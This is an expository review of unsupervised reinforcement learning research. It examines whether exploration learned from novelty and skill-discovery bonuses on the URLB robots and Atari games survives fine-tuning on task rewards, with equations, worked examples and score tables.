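URLB uses three simulated bodies, each with four tasks. The walker has two legs and moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. The quadruped has four legs and moves in three dimensions. Jaco is a robot arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper. Both legged robots have standing, walking and running tasks. The walker's fourth task is to flip, and the quadruped's is to jump. The arm must reach a different position in each of its tasks. The highest possible score is 1,000 per episode for the legged robots and 250 for the arm, as Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*.

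The agent receives either camera images or direct readings of the body's state. With direct readings it does not have to learn to interpret images, so any benefit of pretraining should come mainly from the behaviour it has learned. Laskin and colleagues compared eight bonuses on all twelve tasks with both kinds of input. They saved each agent after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million steps of pretraining, and repeated everything with ten random seeds, about 8,000 runs in total.

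Earlier studies had combined different bonuses with different learning algorithms, so it was hard to tell which of the two had made the difference. URLB trains every agent that uses direct readings with the same algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), and uses a related algorithm for images. The DDPG critic Q learns by reducing the error

(Q(o, a) − r − γQ̄(o′, π(o′)))²

Here o is the observation, a the action, r the reward, o′ the next observation and π the actor. Q̄ is a copy of the critic that moves one per cent of the way towards Q at each update, which keeps the target steady. The actor always produces the same action for a given observation, apart from random noise the program adds.

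The program empties the replay buffer when it switches from pretraining to fine-tuning, so any trace of the bonus has to be in the copied weights of the actor and critic. The networks update once every two steps. When the agent receives direct readings of the state, this amounts to about a million updates in the longest pretraining and 50,000 in fine-tuning.

### How the bonuses work

The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards prediction error. A predictor g guesses the next encoded features z from the current ones and the action:

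r ∝ ‖g(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

The bonus is proportional to the squared distance between the guess and what actually happened. (A variant rewards disagreement among several predictors instead.)

Random network distillation (RND), the bonus that distracted some of the Atari agents of Chen and colleagues, doesn't predict the future. The program creates a network g̃ with random weights and never trains it. A second network g learns to reproduce its output:

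r ∝ ‖g(z) − g̃(z)‖²

The second network's predictions improve only for observations like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation. Random events can keep attracting both ICM and RND agents.

Active pretraining (APT) rewards state entropy. It draws a random batch of past states from the buffer and finds the K states closest to the current one:

r ∝ Σ log ‖z_t − z_j‖, summed over the K nearest states z_j

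URLB sets K to 12 and uses the logarithm of one plus the average distance, so the bonus is never negative. ProtoRL, the other entropy method, measures distances to prototypes, the centres of clusters it learns from the buffer.

The APT bonus for a state can change as the batch changes, even if the environment stays the same. Suppose the state is a position on a line, K is 3, and the batch contains the positions 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 6.0. For an agent at 1.3, the three nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.133, so the bonus is ln(1 + 0.133), or 0.13. At 5.0 the nearest distances are 1.0, 3.6 and 3.8, so the bonus is ln(1 + 2.8), or 1.34. The agent learns to go to 5.0, and a later batch contains 1.1, 1.4, 4.8, 4.9 and 5.2. The bonus at 5.0 has now fallen to 0.15 and the bonus at 1.3 has risen to 0.82, which gives the agent a reason to go back.

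Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025) point out in *SEMDICE* that APT and ProtoRL estimate the entropy of the buffer, which many earlier versions of the policy have filled, and not the entropy of the current policy's own visits. The buffer can therefore contain very varied experience even if the current policy does much the same thing in every episode. Ying and colleagues prove under mild assumptions that when an environment has finitely many states and a large but finite number of actions, the policy with the highest state entropy is very unlikely to be deterministic.

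At a junction with two equally large rooms, a policy that chooses at random covers both. A deterministic policy covers both only if it changes, entering one room until it is familiar and then switching to the other. If training on the bonus stops, the deterministic policy keeps entering the same room. A DDPG actor has much the same limitation, apart from its noise. URLB copies this actor and discards the buffer, so an agent whose behaviour varied widely during pretraining may start fine-tuning with a narrow set of movements.

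### The scores in 2021

Laskin and colleagues report scores as a percentage of what the same learning algorithm reaches after two million steps on the task itself. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the best pretrained agents reached 40 to 70 per cent. Most methods lost 20 to 50 per cent when they learned from images instead of direct readings.

With direct readings, agents that started from random weights were competitive with most of the pretrained ones, but this depended on the robot. On the walker, agents without pretraining averaged 628 points over the four tasks, compared with 624 after two million steps of APT and 676 after RND. On the quadruped, the averages were 254 without pretraining, 464 after APT and 671 after RND. The paper names APT and ProtoRL as the leading methods for direct readings, although in its table RND scores higher than either of them on both the walker and the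 quadruped.

Skill-based methods, which reward high mutual information between skills and states, did worse as a group. Their agents can use only a small range of skill labels, because a network has to identify the label from the agent's behaviour. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), for example, has 16. URLB's episodes also continue after a robot falls over, so Laskin and colleagues suggest that the skills easiest to tell apart are different ways of lying on the ground. In other popular simulations, a fall ends the episode, which teaches the agent to keep its balance before it receives any task reward.

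To study the effect of pretraining length, the researchers averaged the scores within each family of methods, separately for each body and kind of input. In 9 of these 18 comparisons, longer pretraining either did not improve the scores or lowered them. These averages hide large differences between methods, so the table below gives each method's average over the four tasks for each body, calculated from the individual task scores. APS ("Active Pretraining with Successor Features") is a skill-based method that also rewards state entropy.

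| Bonus, body and input | No pretraining | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND, quadruped, readings | 254 | 315 | 535 | 617 | 671 |
| RND, walker, readings | 628 | 706 | 750 | 728 | 676 |
| RND, arm, readings | 100 | 148 | 132 | 122 | 113 |
| ICM, arm, readings | 100 | 146 | 122 | 132 | 120 |
| ICM, arm, images | 31 | 29 | 69 | 79 | 72 |
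| DIAYN, quadruped, readings | 254 | 247 | 321 | 441 | 526 |
| DIAYN, arm, readings | 100 | 48 | 43 | 30 | 20 |
| APS, arm, readings | 100 | 165 | 124 | 101 | 84 |

With RND, longer pretraining steadily raised scores on the quadruped and lowered them on the arm, though the arm still did better after two million steps of RND than with no pretraining. On the arm, agents pretrained for two million steps with either APS or DIAYN scored below agents that started from scratch.

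### Later methods

By 2025, the best methods had passed the old ceiling of 70 per cent. Xiao and colleagues tested SD3, which rewards each skill for visiting regions that the other skills do not. Its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of all runs) was 77 per cent on the original twelve tasks, compared with 75 per cent for two earlier skill-based methods, BeCL and CIC, and 68 per cent for APT. Skill-based methods as a group are therefore no longer behind, though DIAYN still is.

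The Exploratory Diffusion Model of Ying and colleagues reached 80 per cent in 2026, on a version of the benchmark that added a one-legged hopping robot as a fourth body. The next best method, CeSD, reached 71 per cent, and RND reached 59. Ying's model adds random noise to states from the buffer and trains a network to predict the noise. The network makes larger errors on states unlike those in the buffer, and the size of the error is the bonus. A separate, simpler policy learns from this bonus and chooses the actions.

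On the original twelve tasks, SD3's published scores are higher for all four walker tasks, and the Exploratory Diffusion Model's are higher for the other eight. These scores come from different papers and should be compared cautiously, because research groups can report very different scores for the same method. After two million steps of RND and 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the quadruped's walking score was 826 in the original benchmark, 517 in Xiao and colleagues' table and 545 in Ying and colleagues' table. All three used ten seeds, and the gap is far larger than the reported margins of error. A difference of a few percentage points between methods is therefore weak evidence about what their agents retained.

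Researchers also use URLB's bodies for tests without fine-tuning. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such test on 16 tasks, in which new agents learn from images that RND, APT, APS and ProtoRL agents collected but do not use those agents' weights.

### Why longer pretraining can lower the score

If agents kept seeking unusual states after pretraining, that could explain why the RND scores fell on the arm and rose on the quadruped. In experiments by Rajeswar and colleagues, a reaching arm also did worse with the pretrained actor, even without the pretrained critic.

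The walker's scores fit this explanation less well. Between 500,000 and two million steps of RND, its flipping score fell from 685 to 515, while its standing score fell only from 946 to 923. If the walker still tended to throw itself into odd postures, it should have had more trouble standing than flipping. However, standing is easy to learn, since agents without pretraining scored 899, so fine-tuning may have removed the tendency in time. The most direct test would be to record the arm's position throughout fine-tuning. If its exploratory habit survives, the arm should keep leaving the target after finding it, and do so more often after longer pretraining.

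The outdated critic could also cause the decline. If every reward is now zero, URLB's settings imply that the critic's old values halve after roughly 2,300 updates, or 4,700 steps. The critic learns from rewards over three steps plus the discounted value of the state that follows, so without rewards its target is 0.99³, or 97 per cent, of the old value. The slow copy of the critic moves one per cent of the way towards the new value at each update, so the old values shrink by about 0.03 per cent per update.

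This calculation assumes that the critic matches its target immediately and that the agent keeps visiting the states in question. Under those conditions, almost nothing remains of the old values after 100,000 steps. An outdated critic could still do lasting damage early on by changing the actor and leading the agent away from the reward.

Combining the pretrained actor with a new critic tests this explanation. When Rajeswar and colleagues did this, scores rose, so the pretrained critic probably causes some of the harm. The result for the reaching arm suggests that it does not cause all of it. However, a new critic's first estimates are arbitrary, and an actor that learns from them can lose good behaviour along with bad. An experimenter could avoid this by holding the actor fixed for the first few thousand steps, until the new critic has learned something about the task.

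Another possibility is that long training makes the networks worse at learning anything new, which researchers call plasticity loss. In a network that has lost plasticity, many units may give the same output for every input, or the weights may have grown so large that normal updates hardly affect the output. A related problem is primacy bias, the overfitting to early experience that Schulz and Scheuber mention. After the switch, a URLB agent can no longer train on that experience, but its effects may remain in the weights.

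Plasticity loss should get worse with more updates, whether or not a task rewards movement. Yet quadrupeds with RND kept improving up to two million steps, with the same number of updates as the arms that got worse. Ying and colleagues' agents, which used the same DDPG settings, also did substantially better after longer pretraining. A large number of updates is therefore not enough to make fine-tuning worse. Some bonuses may still damage the networks more than others, for example by producing larger or more erratic rewards.

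An experimenter can measure plasticity directly by training pretrained and new networks to produce the same arbitrary outputs and comparing how fast they learn. To separate the effect of the behaviour from that of the old weights, the experimenter can train a new network to imitate the pretrained actor and then fine-tune it. The new network should learn the task faster than the original if the old weights were the problem, and should have the same difficulty if the behaviour was the problem.

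The bonus also changes during pretraining, as in the example of the positions on a line. The saved actor was seeking whatever was unfamiliar when it was saved. Early in pretraining, this may be ordinary movement, but a million steps later it may be a contorted posture, which is a worse starting point for most tasks. URLB's buffer holds only the last million steps, so an APT agent can also earn a large bonus for returning to states it last visited more than a million steps earlier.

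Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) describe an additional problem with skill-based methods in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*. The buffer stores each sequence of movements with the skill label that produced it, but the label's meaning changes as training continues. A label that once produced forward walking may later stand for a left turn, while the old walking sequence still carries it. Training on such examples gives the networks contradictory information, and using each one in more updates makes the problem worse. The researchers address this by recalculating the labels from the network's current interpretation of each sequence.

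Unlike URLB, Park's group freezes the skill policy and trains a controller to choose among its skills, so their results do not establish that changing labels caused the decline in DIAYN's scores on the arm. An experimenter could test how much a changing bonus matters by holding the bonus fixed for the last part of pretraining, so that the actor and critic can settle, and then fine-tuning as usual. Saving many agents a few thousand steps apart would also help. If pursuing temporary novelties caused the decline, fine-tuned scores should rise and fall between neighbouring saves, whereas plasticity loss would more likely lower them gradually.

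These causes can also act together. With ICM, longer pretraining lowered the arm's average score from 146 to 120 with direct readings but raised it from 29 to 72 with images. The target positions are the same in both cases, so a tendency to wander should lower the score in both. Agents that use images may have gained more from better vision than they lost through wandering, or they may have developed less of a tendency to wander, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

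### What the final score leaves out

Two arms can get the same score while behaving differently. Suppose an episode lasts 250 steps and the arm earns one point for each step at the target. One arm takes 150 steps to find the target and then stays there, scoring 100. Another finds it after 20 steps but keeps leaving, and spends 100 of the remaining 230 steps there, so it also scores 100. Only the second arm explores after finding the reward. An average over ten seeds, four tasks and several methods mixes such cases together.

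A high score does not rule out a tendency to explore that has outlasted pretraining. If a task gives reward at every step, an agent with a nearly perfect score has no time left to explore. It might still explore when doing so would not reduce its reward, such as during a pause between two tasks, but URLB contains no such situation.

Better exploration during pretraining does not always lead to better task scores. Ying and colleagues also measured how much of seven mazes each method covered in 100,000 steps. MEPOL, an older entropy method, covered 59 per cent of the largest maze, while RND covered 33 per cent. But on the robots, RND had the higher interquartile mean after fine-tuning, at 59 per cent to MEPOL's 48. Mazes and robots are very different environments, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference, but it is a reason not to infer exploration from task scores.

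The same researchers also trained a more expressive policy to reproduce the varied behaviour in the buffer. During fine-tuning, they penalised it for moving too far from its pretrained form, to preserve some of the old behaviour. It did better than other methods of its type but worse than the simpler policy. They suspect that 100,000 steps were too few to train it properly. The preserved behaviour may also have limited its performance, and the score doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

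A longer fine-tuning phase shows whether an advantage from pretraining lasts. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) compares agents over up to a billion steps of fine-tuning in 2,048 environments. DIAYN pretraining gave a slight head start in some benchmarks, but this soon disappeared. Agents pretrained on goals they set themselves stayed ahead throughout. Useful skills could produce this lasting advantage even if the exploratory behaviour did not persist.

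Lee and colleagues come closer to measuring behaviour. They compared methods by state entropy during pretraining and by task score after fine-tuning. Their own method scored highest among the entropy-based methods on both measures. To test whether exploration persists, an experimenter would have to measure entropy again after fine-tuning and compare it with that of equally successful agents that had no pretraining. A robot arm's visits to places away from both the target and the path to it would be especially informative.

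Even a clear difference in entropy would not establish a drive, because URLB's actors have no memory of where they have been. Testing for one would require an agent with memory. An experimenter could let the agent explore one of two similar areas, with no reward in either, and then check whether it prefers the other.

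## Atari agents trained on novelty and then given the game score

Of the published experiments, the one in *Beyond Fine-Tuning* comes closest to testing whether exploration outlasts its bonus. Campos and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with a novelty bonus and no score, then replaced the bonus with the game score. The agents made about 4 billion decisions during pretraining, compared with 2 million in URLB, and up to 1.25 billion during the task, compared with 100,000. They also had a memory of the current episode, which URLB's actors lack, so they could in principle have had a drive towards novelty.

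### Bonuses that fade

An agent can keep exploring after the switch only if it was already exploring, and many bonuses do not ensure this. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that trains indefinitely on a prediction-error bonus in a deterministic environment. The predictor eventually makes no errors, so the bonus is zero everywhere and no longer favours one policy over another.

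The final policy may explore little even while the bonus is still large. At any moment, some deterministic policy is optimal for the bonus, but such a policy covers only part of the environment unless it keeps changing, as in the example of the junction with two equally large rooms.

Lee and colleagues therefore keep the earlier policies. At the start of each episode, the program picks one at random and follows it to the end. In a simulated task with a robot arm, their method found hidden goals faster than an ordinary curiosity bonus did, but only about as quickly when they left out this step.

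Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) give an algorithm of this kind in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. In each round, the program estimates how often its current mixture of policies visits each state, trains a new policy on a reward that is higher for states the mixture visits less often, and adds that policy to the mixture with a small weight. They prove that the mixture's state entropy comes within any chosen margin of the maximum after a finite number of rounds. A single policy with the same average visits also exists, but it has to act at random wherever the policies in the mixture disagree, and the algorithm does not compute it.

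*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* shows the problem in a small grid world, where narrow corridors connect a central room to several others. Agents trained with RND, APT and similar bonuses visited many regions over all of pretraining, but paths sampled from individual policies often stayed in one region.

### The Never Give Up reward

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a bonus that does not fade. It combines novelty within the current episode with novelty across all the agent's episodes. Campos's group used this bonus for pretraining.

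For the first part, the program stores an encoded version f(s) of every observation in the current episode. It compares each new observation with the most similar ones in this memory:

r_episodic = 1 / (√(Σ K(f(s_t), f(s_i))) + c)

K measures similarity and equals 1 for identical observations, and c is a small constant. The sum roughly counts earlier visits. If the agent has already been in exactly the same state four times in this episode, the bonus is about 1/√4, or 0.5, and after nine visits it is about 0.33. The memory is emptied at the start of each episode, so the same places give a high bonus again.

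The second part multiplies this bonus by a factor based on RND:

r = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5), where α = 1 + (error − average error) / standard deviation

When an observation's RND error is two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and the bonus triples. When the error is below average, α is below 1, but the formula uses 1 instead. An observation that has become familiar over the agent's lifetime can therefore lose the extra reward for rarity, but never the reward for being new within the episode.

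If an agent has visited each of a game's 20 rooms a million times, a bonus of 1/√n, where n counts visits to a room over the agent's lifetime, will have fallen to 0.001. The Never Give Up reward still encourages the agent to visit every room in each episode, and gives it less for returning to a room within the same episode. Touring the rooms therefore remains a good policy however long pretraining lasts. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) reports a similar contrast in agents that received both kinds of bonus. The lifelong bonus shrank greatly over training, and the episodic bonus was the larger of the two for most of training.

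The encoder learns by predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive observations, which teaches it to ignore changes that the agent does not cause. To test this, Puigdomènech Badia's group built mazes whose walls changed colour at random at every step. The agent entered a new maze in each episode and never received a task reward. It learned to follow each branch as far as possible and then backtrack, sometimes for dozens of steps, to reach a part it had not seen. Agents with plain RND, or with an untrained encoder, learned only to avoid the walls, because hitting one ended the episode.

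Because the mazes were new, the successful agent could not have relied on a memorised route. It had to use some record of where it had been, which its network's memory layer can hold. The network also received the previous step's bonus as an input. Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that bonuses for novelty within an episode depend on the agent's history, so how much an agent benefits from them depends on its network's memory. This search is closer to a drive than anything URLB's actors could do, although the agent was still receiving the bonus.

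A bonus that never fades also keeps influencing the agent when it should be pursuing the score. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that the value function encodes the exploratory behaviour, which therefore "cannot be easily turned off". To solve this, they trained 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. In Pong, an agent with a single policy that always received the bonus lost by 9.4 points on average, while the 32-policy agent won by 19.6 when it used the policy with a bonus weight of 0.

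Sharing a network still lowered scores in some games. In Breakout, the policy with no bonus scored 533, while a similar agent trained only on the score reached 838. The researchers suspect that what the network learned from the bonus interfered slightly with learning the game. The lower score is not evidence that exploratory behaviour persists after the bonus stops, because the bonus was still training the other 31 policies in the same network.

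### Three ways to start the task

Campos and colleagues pretrained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games for up to 16 billion frames, with the agent choosing an action every four frames. They then trained agents on the game score for up to 5 billion frames, with three random seeds for each condition. They report human-normalised scores, where 0 matches random play and 100 matches a human tester.

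Before any training on the score, agents pretrained with Never Give Up had a median score of 82 across the 57 games and reached human level in 27 of them. Exploring therefore raises the score in many games, as it did for the curious agents of Burda's group, so continued exploration in those games would not count as persistence.

The agent's network has layers that process the image, a memory layer, and output layers that estimate the value of each action. The researchers compared three sets of starting weights. One group of agents started with random weights, and another with a full copy of the pretrained network, which is ordinary fine-tuning. A third group started with the pretrained image and memory layers but random output layers. These agents lacked the pretrained network's ranking of actions, so they did not start out exploring like the pretrained agent.

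The researchers also tested each set of starting weights with their own method, Behavior Transfer. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, which the new agent can use in two ways.

One way is through "flights", periods in which the frozen policy controls the agent. At each step outside a flight, the program starts one with a probability of at most 10 per cent. The probability that a flight lasts n steps is proportional to 1/n², so about 61 per cent of flights last a single step, 6 per cent last ten steps or more, and 0.6 per cent last a hundred or more. The rare long flights can take the agent to places it would hardly ever reach by single random actions.

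The other way to use the frozen policy is to give the agent an extra action, which takes the single step that policy would take. The agent learns a value for this action as it does for any other, so it can choose the action when it helps and ignore it otherwise. The agent can still use the extra action during testing, when flights are no longer available.

The table gives the median human-normalised scores after 5 billion frames. The six hard games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, are those where rewards are difficult to find.

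| Starting weights | All 57 games | All 57 games, with frozen policy | Six hard games | Six hard games, with frozen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 490 | 539 | 32 | 193 |
| Copied except output layers | 669 | 626 | 109 | 200 |
| All copied | 508 | 530 | 105 | 168 |

Copying the pretrained weights more than tripled the median score in the hard games, but agents did just as well without the pretrained output layers. Most of the gain therefore probably came from better features rather than from exploratory behaviour that survived fine-tuning.

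Krull may be an exception. Agents with random starting weights scored about 10,000 there, and copying everything except the output layers raised this only to 12,000. Agents with a full copy averaged 372,000, though scores varied greatly between runs, and agents with random weights and the frozen policy averaged 407,000. The pretrained behaviour itself seems to have made the difference, and in the agents with a full copy it must have lasted long enough to affect what they learned. It may have led them to rewards that other agents missed, or it may already have earned a high score that fine-tuning only had to preserve.

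In other games, copying the output layers lowered scores. In Seaquest, agents scored 189,000 when they started from random weights, 630,000 when they started with copies of all the pretrained layers except the output layers, and 32,000 with a full copy. The three setups ranked in the same order in Amidar and Wizard of Wor.

A frozen policy also helped when it was trained with RND, whose bonus can fade. In the hard games, agents with random starting weights had a median of 145 with a frozen RND policy, 193 with a frozen Never Give Up policy and 32 with no frozen policy. RND's prediction errors shrink during training, but the program divides them by their running standard deviation, which also shrinks. Campos's group suggests that this kind of rescaling may keep the bonus from fading in practice.

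### How the agents used the frozen policy

In a subset of 12 games, agents with both flights and the extra action had a median score of 368. Agents with only one of the two had a median of 224, and agents without a frozen policy had a median of 196. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining flights with the extra action.

The pattern differs between games. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents scored 1,478 without the frozen policy, 6,433 with the extra action, 11,152 with flights and 13,266 with both. In James Bond, flights reduced the score from 6,056 to 1,615. These figures need some caution. In five of the 12 games, the paper gives the same results for flights alone as it gives elsewhere for the full method, so one of the two tables probably contains an error.

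The agent's use of the extra action peaked early in training and then slowly declined. The researchers suggest that the frozen policy collects plenty of points in an episode but does many other things between rewards. Since the agent discounts later rewards, it eventually does better by taking a more direct route.

This decline shows that the agents used the exploring policy less as they got better at the game. Like other designs that keep a frozen copy, this one does not show whether exploration persists in weights that continue to be trained.

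It is also an imperfect measure of how much the new agent behaves like the old one. If the frozen policy would move left, choosing the extra action has the same result as choosing "left", and the program trains both values on the same return. An agent could therefore make the same moves as the frozen policy for a whole episode without ever choosing the extra action.

### Games with altered rewards

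Campos's group changed the rewards in two games to test whether the frozen policy helps when exploring does not earn points. In the altered Ms Pacman, the agent earns points only for eating ghosts, which it can do for a short time after eating a special pellet. Ordinary dots earn nothing in the easy version, and each one subtracts 10 points in the hard version. In the altered Hero, the agent earns 1,000 points for each miner it rescues. Blasting through a wall with dynamite has no penalty in the easy version and a 300-point penalty in the hard one.

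Every version of a game used the same pretrained agents. The table gives average scores after 5 billion frames of training, except for the pretrained policy, which was not trained on the score. The last column is for agents that started with random weights and had the frozen policy.

| Task | Pretrained policy | Random weights | All weights copied | Frozen policy available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
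| Ms Pacman, original | 1,360 | 11,407 | 8,359 | 10,984 |
| Ms Pacman, easy | 146 | 8,375 | 8,356 | 8,789 |
| Ms Pacman, hard | −898 | 2,836 | 1,891 | 7,868 |
| Hero, original | 9,298 | 43,762 | 46,848 | 42,675 |
| Hero, easy | 1,351 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,665 |
| Hero, hard | −1,473 | 2,677 | 700 | 3,547 |

Campos and colleagues conclude that copied weights speed up learning but often lower final scores. In the four altered tasks, however, final scores were lower only in the two hard versions, and in the hard version of Ms Pacman the fully copied agents varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain. The fully copied agents also did worse in the original Ms Pacman, but another table in the same paper gives their score there as 11,510, which is as good as starting from random weights. The clearest case of a lower final score is the hard version of Hero, where all three fully copied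 agents ended at exactly 700.

There are two ways to explain such a result. The agents may have kept a bias towards exploring and explored too much, still blasting walls or collecting dots that lost them points. Or the pretrained weights may have been a poor starting point, from which the agents soon settled on a weak strategy and explored too little to find a better one.

In Hero, the number of walls the agents blasted can be estimated from their scores. The pretrained policy scored 1,351 in the easy version, which corresponds to about 1.35 rescues per episode. It should behave the same way in the hard version, because it does not learn and the game itself is unchanged. It scored 2,824 points lower there, which at 300 points per wall is about nine walls per episode.

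The simplest way for the fully copied agents to score 700 is to rescue one miner and blast one wall. If they did this, fine-tuning had removed almost all of their wall-blasting. Agents that started from random weights scored close to 2,700, which would be three rescues and one wall. The fully copied agents therefore seem to have done badly because they stopped after the first rescue, not because they kept exploring. This supports the explanation that they had a poor starting point, at least for behaviour that the task punishes. They could still have kept exploratory habits that don't lower the score, such as wandering through open passages.

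*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* describes how such a poor start can happen. In Crafter, pretrained agents often unlearned all their useful behaviour early in fine-tuning, including moving around to interact with objects. The researchers suggest that the task rewards were rarer than the pretraining rewards and of a different size. The agent therefore earned much less than predicted by the values it had learned in pretraining, and each update lowered the values of the actions it had just taken. These were mostly the actions it had preferred, so it lost its pretrained behaviour first.

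Lowering the learning rate and rescaling the task rewards to match the pretraining rewards helped somewhat, but the agents then learned more slowly or ended with lower scores than agents trained from scratch. In a simulated house-tidying task, where one form of pretraining closely resembled the final task, performance dipped only slightly when training switched to the final task.

Long pretraining could also have damaged the networks through plasticity loss or primacy bias. But agents that went through the same pretraining and kept everything except the output layers had the highest median over the 57 games. Any serious damage would therefore have to be mainly in the output layers, which also contain the old ranking of actions. The results don't show whether these layers were damaged or worked well but started with the wrong values.

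### Was the loss of exploration measured?

Campos and colleagues write that the agent "quickly disregarded" its exploratory behaviour once it received rewards, and they attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. They did not count the rooms or distinct states that the fine-tuned agents visited, or otherwise measure exploration after the switch, so their conclusion rests on learning curves and final scores. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) later cited their work for the claim that agents may forget exploratory skills, again without mentioning that exploration had not been measured after the switch.

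The best evidence that fine-tuning erodes pretrained exploration comes from Montezuma's Revenge. All three agents that started with a full copy of the pretrained weights ended with 2,500 points, while agents that started from the same weights but could also use the frozen pretrained policy averaged 11,473. Access to the frozen policy should have added little if fine-tuning had left the old exploration intact.

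Longer random excursions also did not fully explain the benefit. Agents that repeated a randomly chosen action for a random number of steps averaged only 1,467, so what the frozen policy did during its flights mattered. The comparison strongly suggests that the fine-tuned agents explored less than the frozen policy, but not that they had stopped exploring. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) reports that, in another experiment with this game, fine-tuned agents still left the first room quickly, although they had never seen it in pretraining.

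A change in the network's inputs may also have contributed to the loss. According to the paper's appendix, the policy received its latest bonus as an input during pretraining, but the description of training on the score mentions only the game image. If the policy had learned to use the bonus to tell whether it was somewhere new, it would have lost that information when training switched to the score, and its exploration could have weakened before any weights changed. Running the copied agent for a few episodes without updates, once with the bonus as an input and once without, would show how much of the loss was immediate.

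Other researchers would have to rebuild the experiment to check this, because Campos and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2021 workshop, did not release their code. Puigdomènech Badia's group had already used a suitable measure, the number of rooms an agent visited in the game Pitfall, which averaged 46 per episode. An experimenter could count rooms at regular intervals during fine-tuning, both for agents with a full copy of the pretrained weights and for agents without the pretrained output layers. Once the two groups' scores had levelled off and matched, the experimenter could place both in a part of the game with no rewards in reach. If the fully copied agents then visited more rooms, the ranking of actions learned in pretraining would still be affecting their behaviour.

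## Discovered skills adapted to a single task

Researchers usually adapt only one discovered skill to a task, so much of the variety in behaviour can disappear before the task reward changes any weights. Campos and colleagues attributed their Atari agents' loss of exploration to forgetting, but an agent that starts a task with only one of its many skills has less exploratory behaviour to forget.

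### How DIAYN finds its skills

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, which many later methods extend or use for comparison. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill label z at random and gives it to the policy as an extra input until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, receives only the current state s and outputs a probability q(z|s) for each label. At each step the agent receives the reward

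r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With 8 equally likely labels, p(z) is 1/8. If the discriminator gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the reward is −0.105 + 2.079, or about 1.97 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) The reward is 0 if the discriminator does no better than chance and 2.08 if it is certain of the correct label.

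The discriminator learns to identify the label, and the policy learns to reach states that make this easy. Both benefit from the same outcome, so a small accidental difference in behaviour between two labels tends to grow. Skills may still overlap for a while. In one test the agent started in a narrow hallway, and all its skills went down the hallway and separated in the room beyond, because the agent maximises its total reward rather than the reward of the next step.

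The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between states and skills, which measures how much the state reveals about the label:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

H stands for entropy, or uncertainty, and E for an average over skills and the states they visit. The program cannot compute the true probability p(z|s), so it uses the discriminator's estimate q(z|s). The resulting error always has the same sign:

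E[log p(z|s)] − E[log q(z|s)] = E[KL(p ‖ q)] ≥ 0

The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is never negative. The average reward therefore cannot exceed the mutual information, and the gap between them shrinks as the discriminator improves.

DIAYN also gives each skill a small reward for acting randomly. A skill that acts randomly near another skill's states will sometimes stray into them and become hard to identify, so this reward pushes the skills apart. On a simulated cheetah, DIAYN produced skills for running forwards and backwards at various speeds, doing flips and falling over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many curves, though never in a straight line.

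### Variety across skills and within one skill

Mutual information can also be written from the point of view of the states:

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

DIAYN tries to maximise the difference between H(S), the variety of states across all skills, and H(S|Z), the average variety within one skill. This difference is the variety that the agent loses on average when it is limited to a single skill.

Suppose a grid has 64 squares and each of 8 skills visits its own 8 squares equally often. If the agent picks a skill at random in each episode, it covers all 64 squares over many episodes, and the entropy of its visits is ln 64, or 4.16 nats. If it always uses the same skill, it covers only 8 squares, and the entropy is 2.08 nats. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for two skills, splitting a grid evenly is optimal when the agent gets no reward for random actions and close to optimal when it does.

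The discriminator's reward would be just as high if each skill stood still on its own square, so only the reward for random actions encourages skills to wander. Xiao and colleagues' method, SD3, therefore adds a bonus for exploring within each skill. In a simplified setting with discrete states, this bonus is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of times the skill has visited the state. In a maze, a bonus weight of 0.02 left areas unexplored and 0.08 made the paths unstable, while 0.04 produced skills that explored widely and were still easy to tell apart. An SD3 skill may therefore bring more exploratory behaviour to a task than a DIAYN skill, unless the bonus has faded by the time fine-tuning starts.

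To measure what fine-tuning removes, an experimenter should compare the fine-tuned agent with the chosen skill before fine-tuning, not with the whole set of skills. The other skill labels are also worth testing. The network still accepts them after fine-tuning, so running the agent with each one would show whether training a single skill has altered the rest.

### Fine-tuning the best skill

In their fine-tuning experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill that already earned the most task reward and continued training it on that reward. They did this for the cheetah, the ant and a one-legged hopper, with five random seeds. In all three cases, the agents learned faster than those that started from random weights. The comparison leaves out pretraining time, on the assumption that time spent without a task reward need not be counted or that it can be spread over many tasks.

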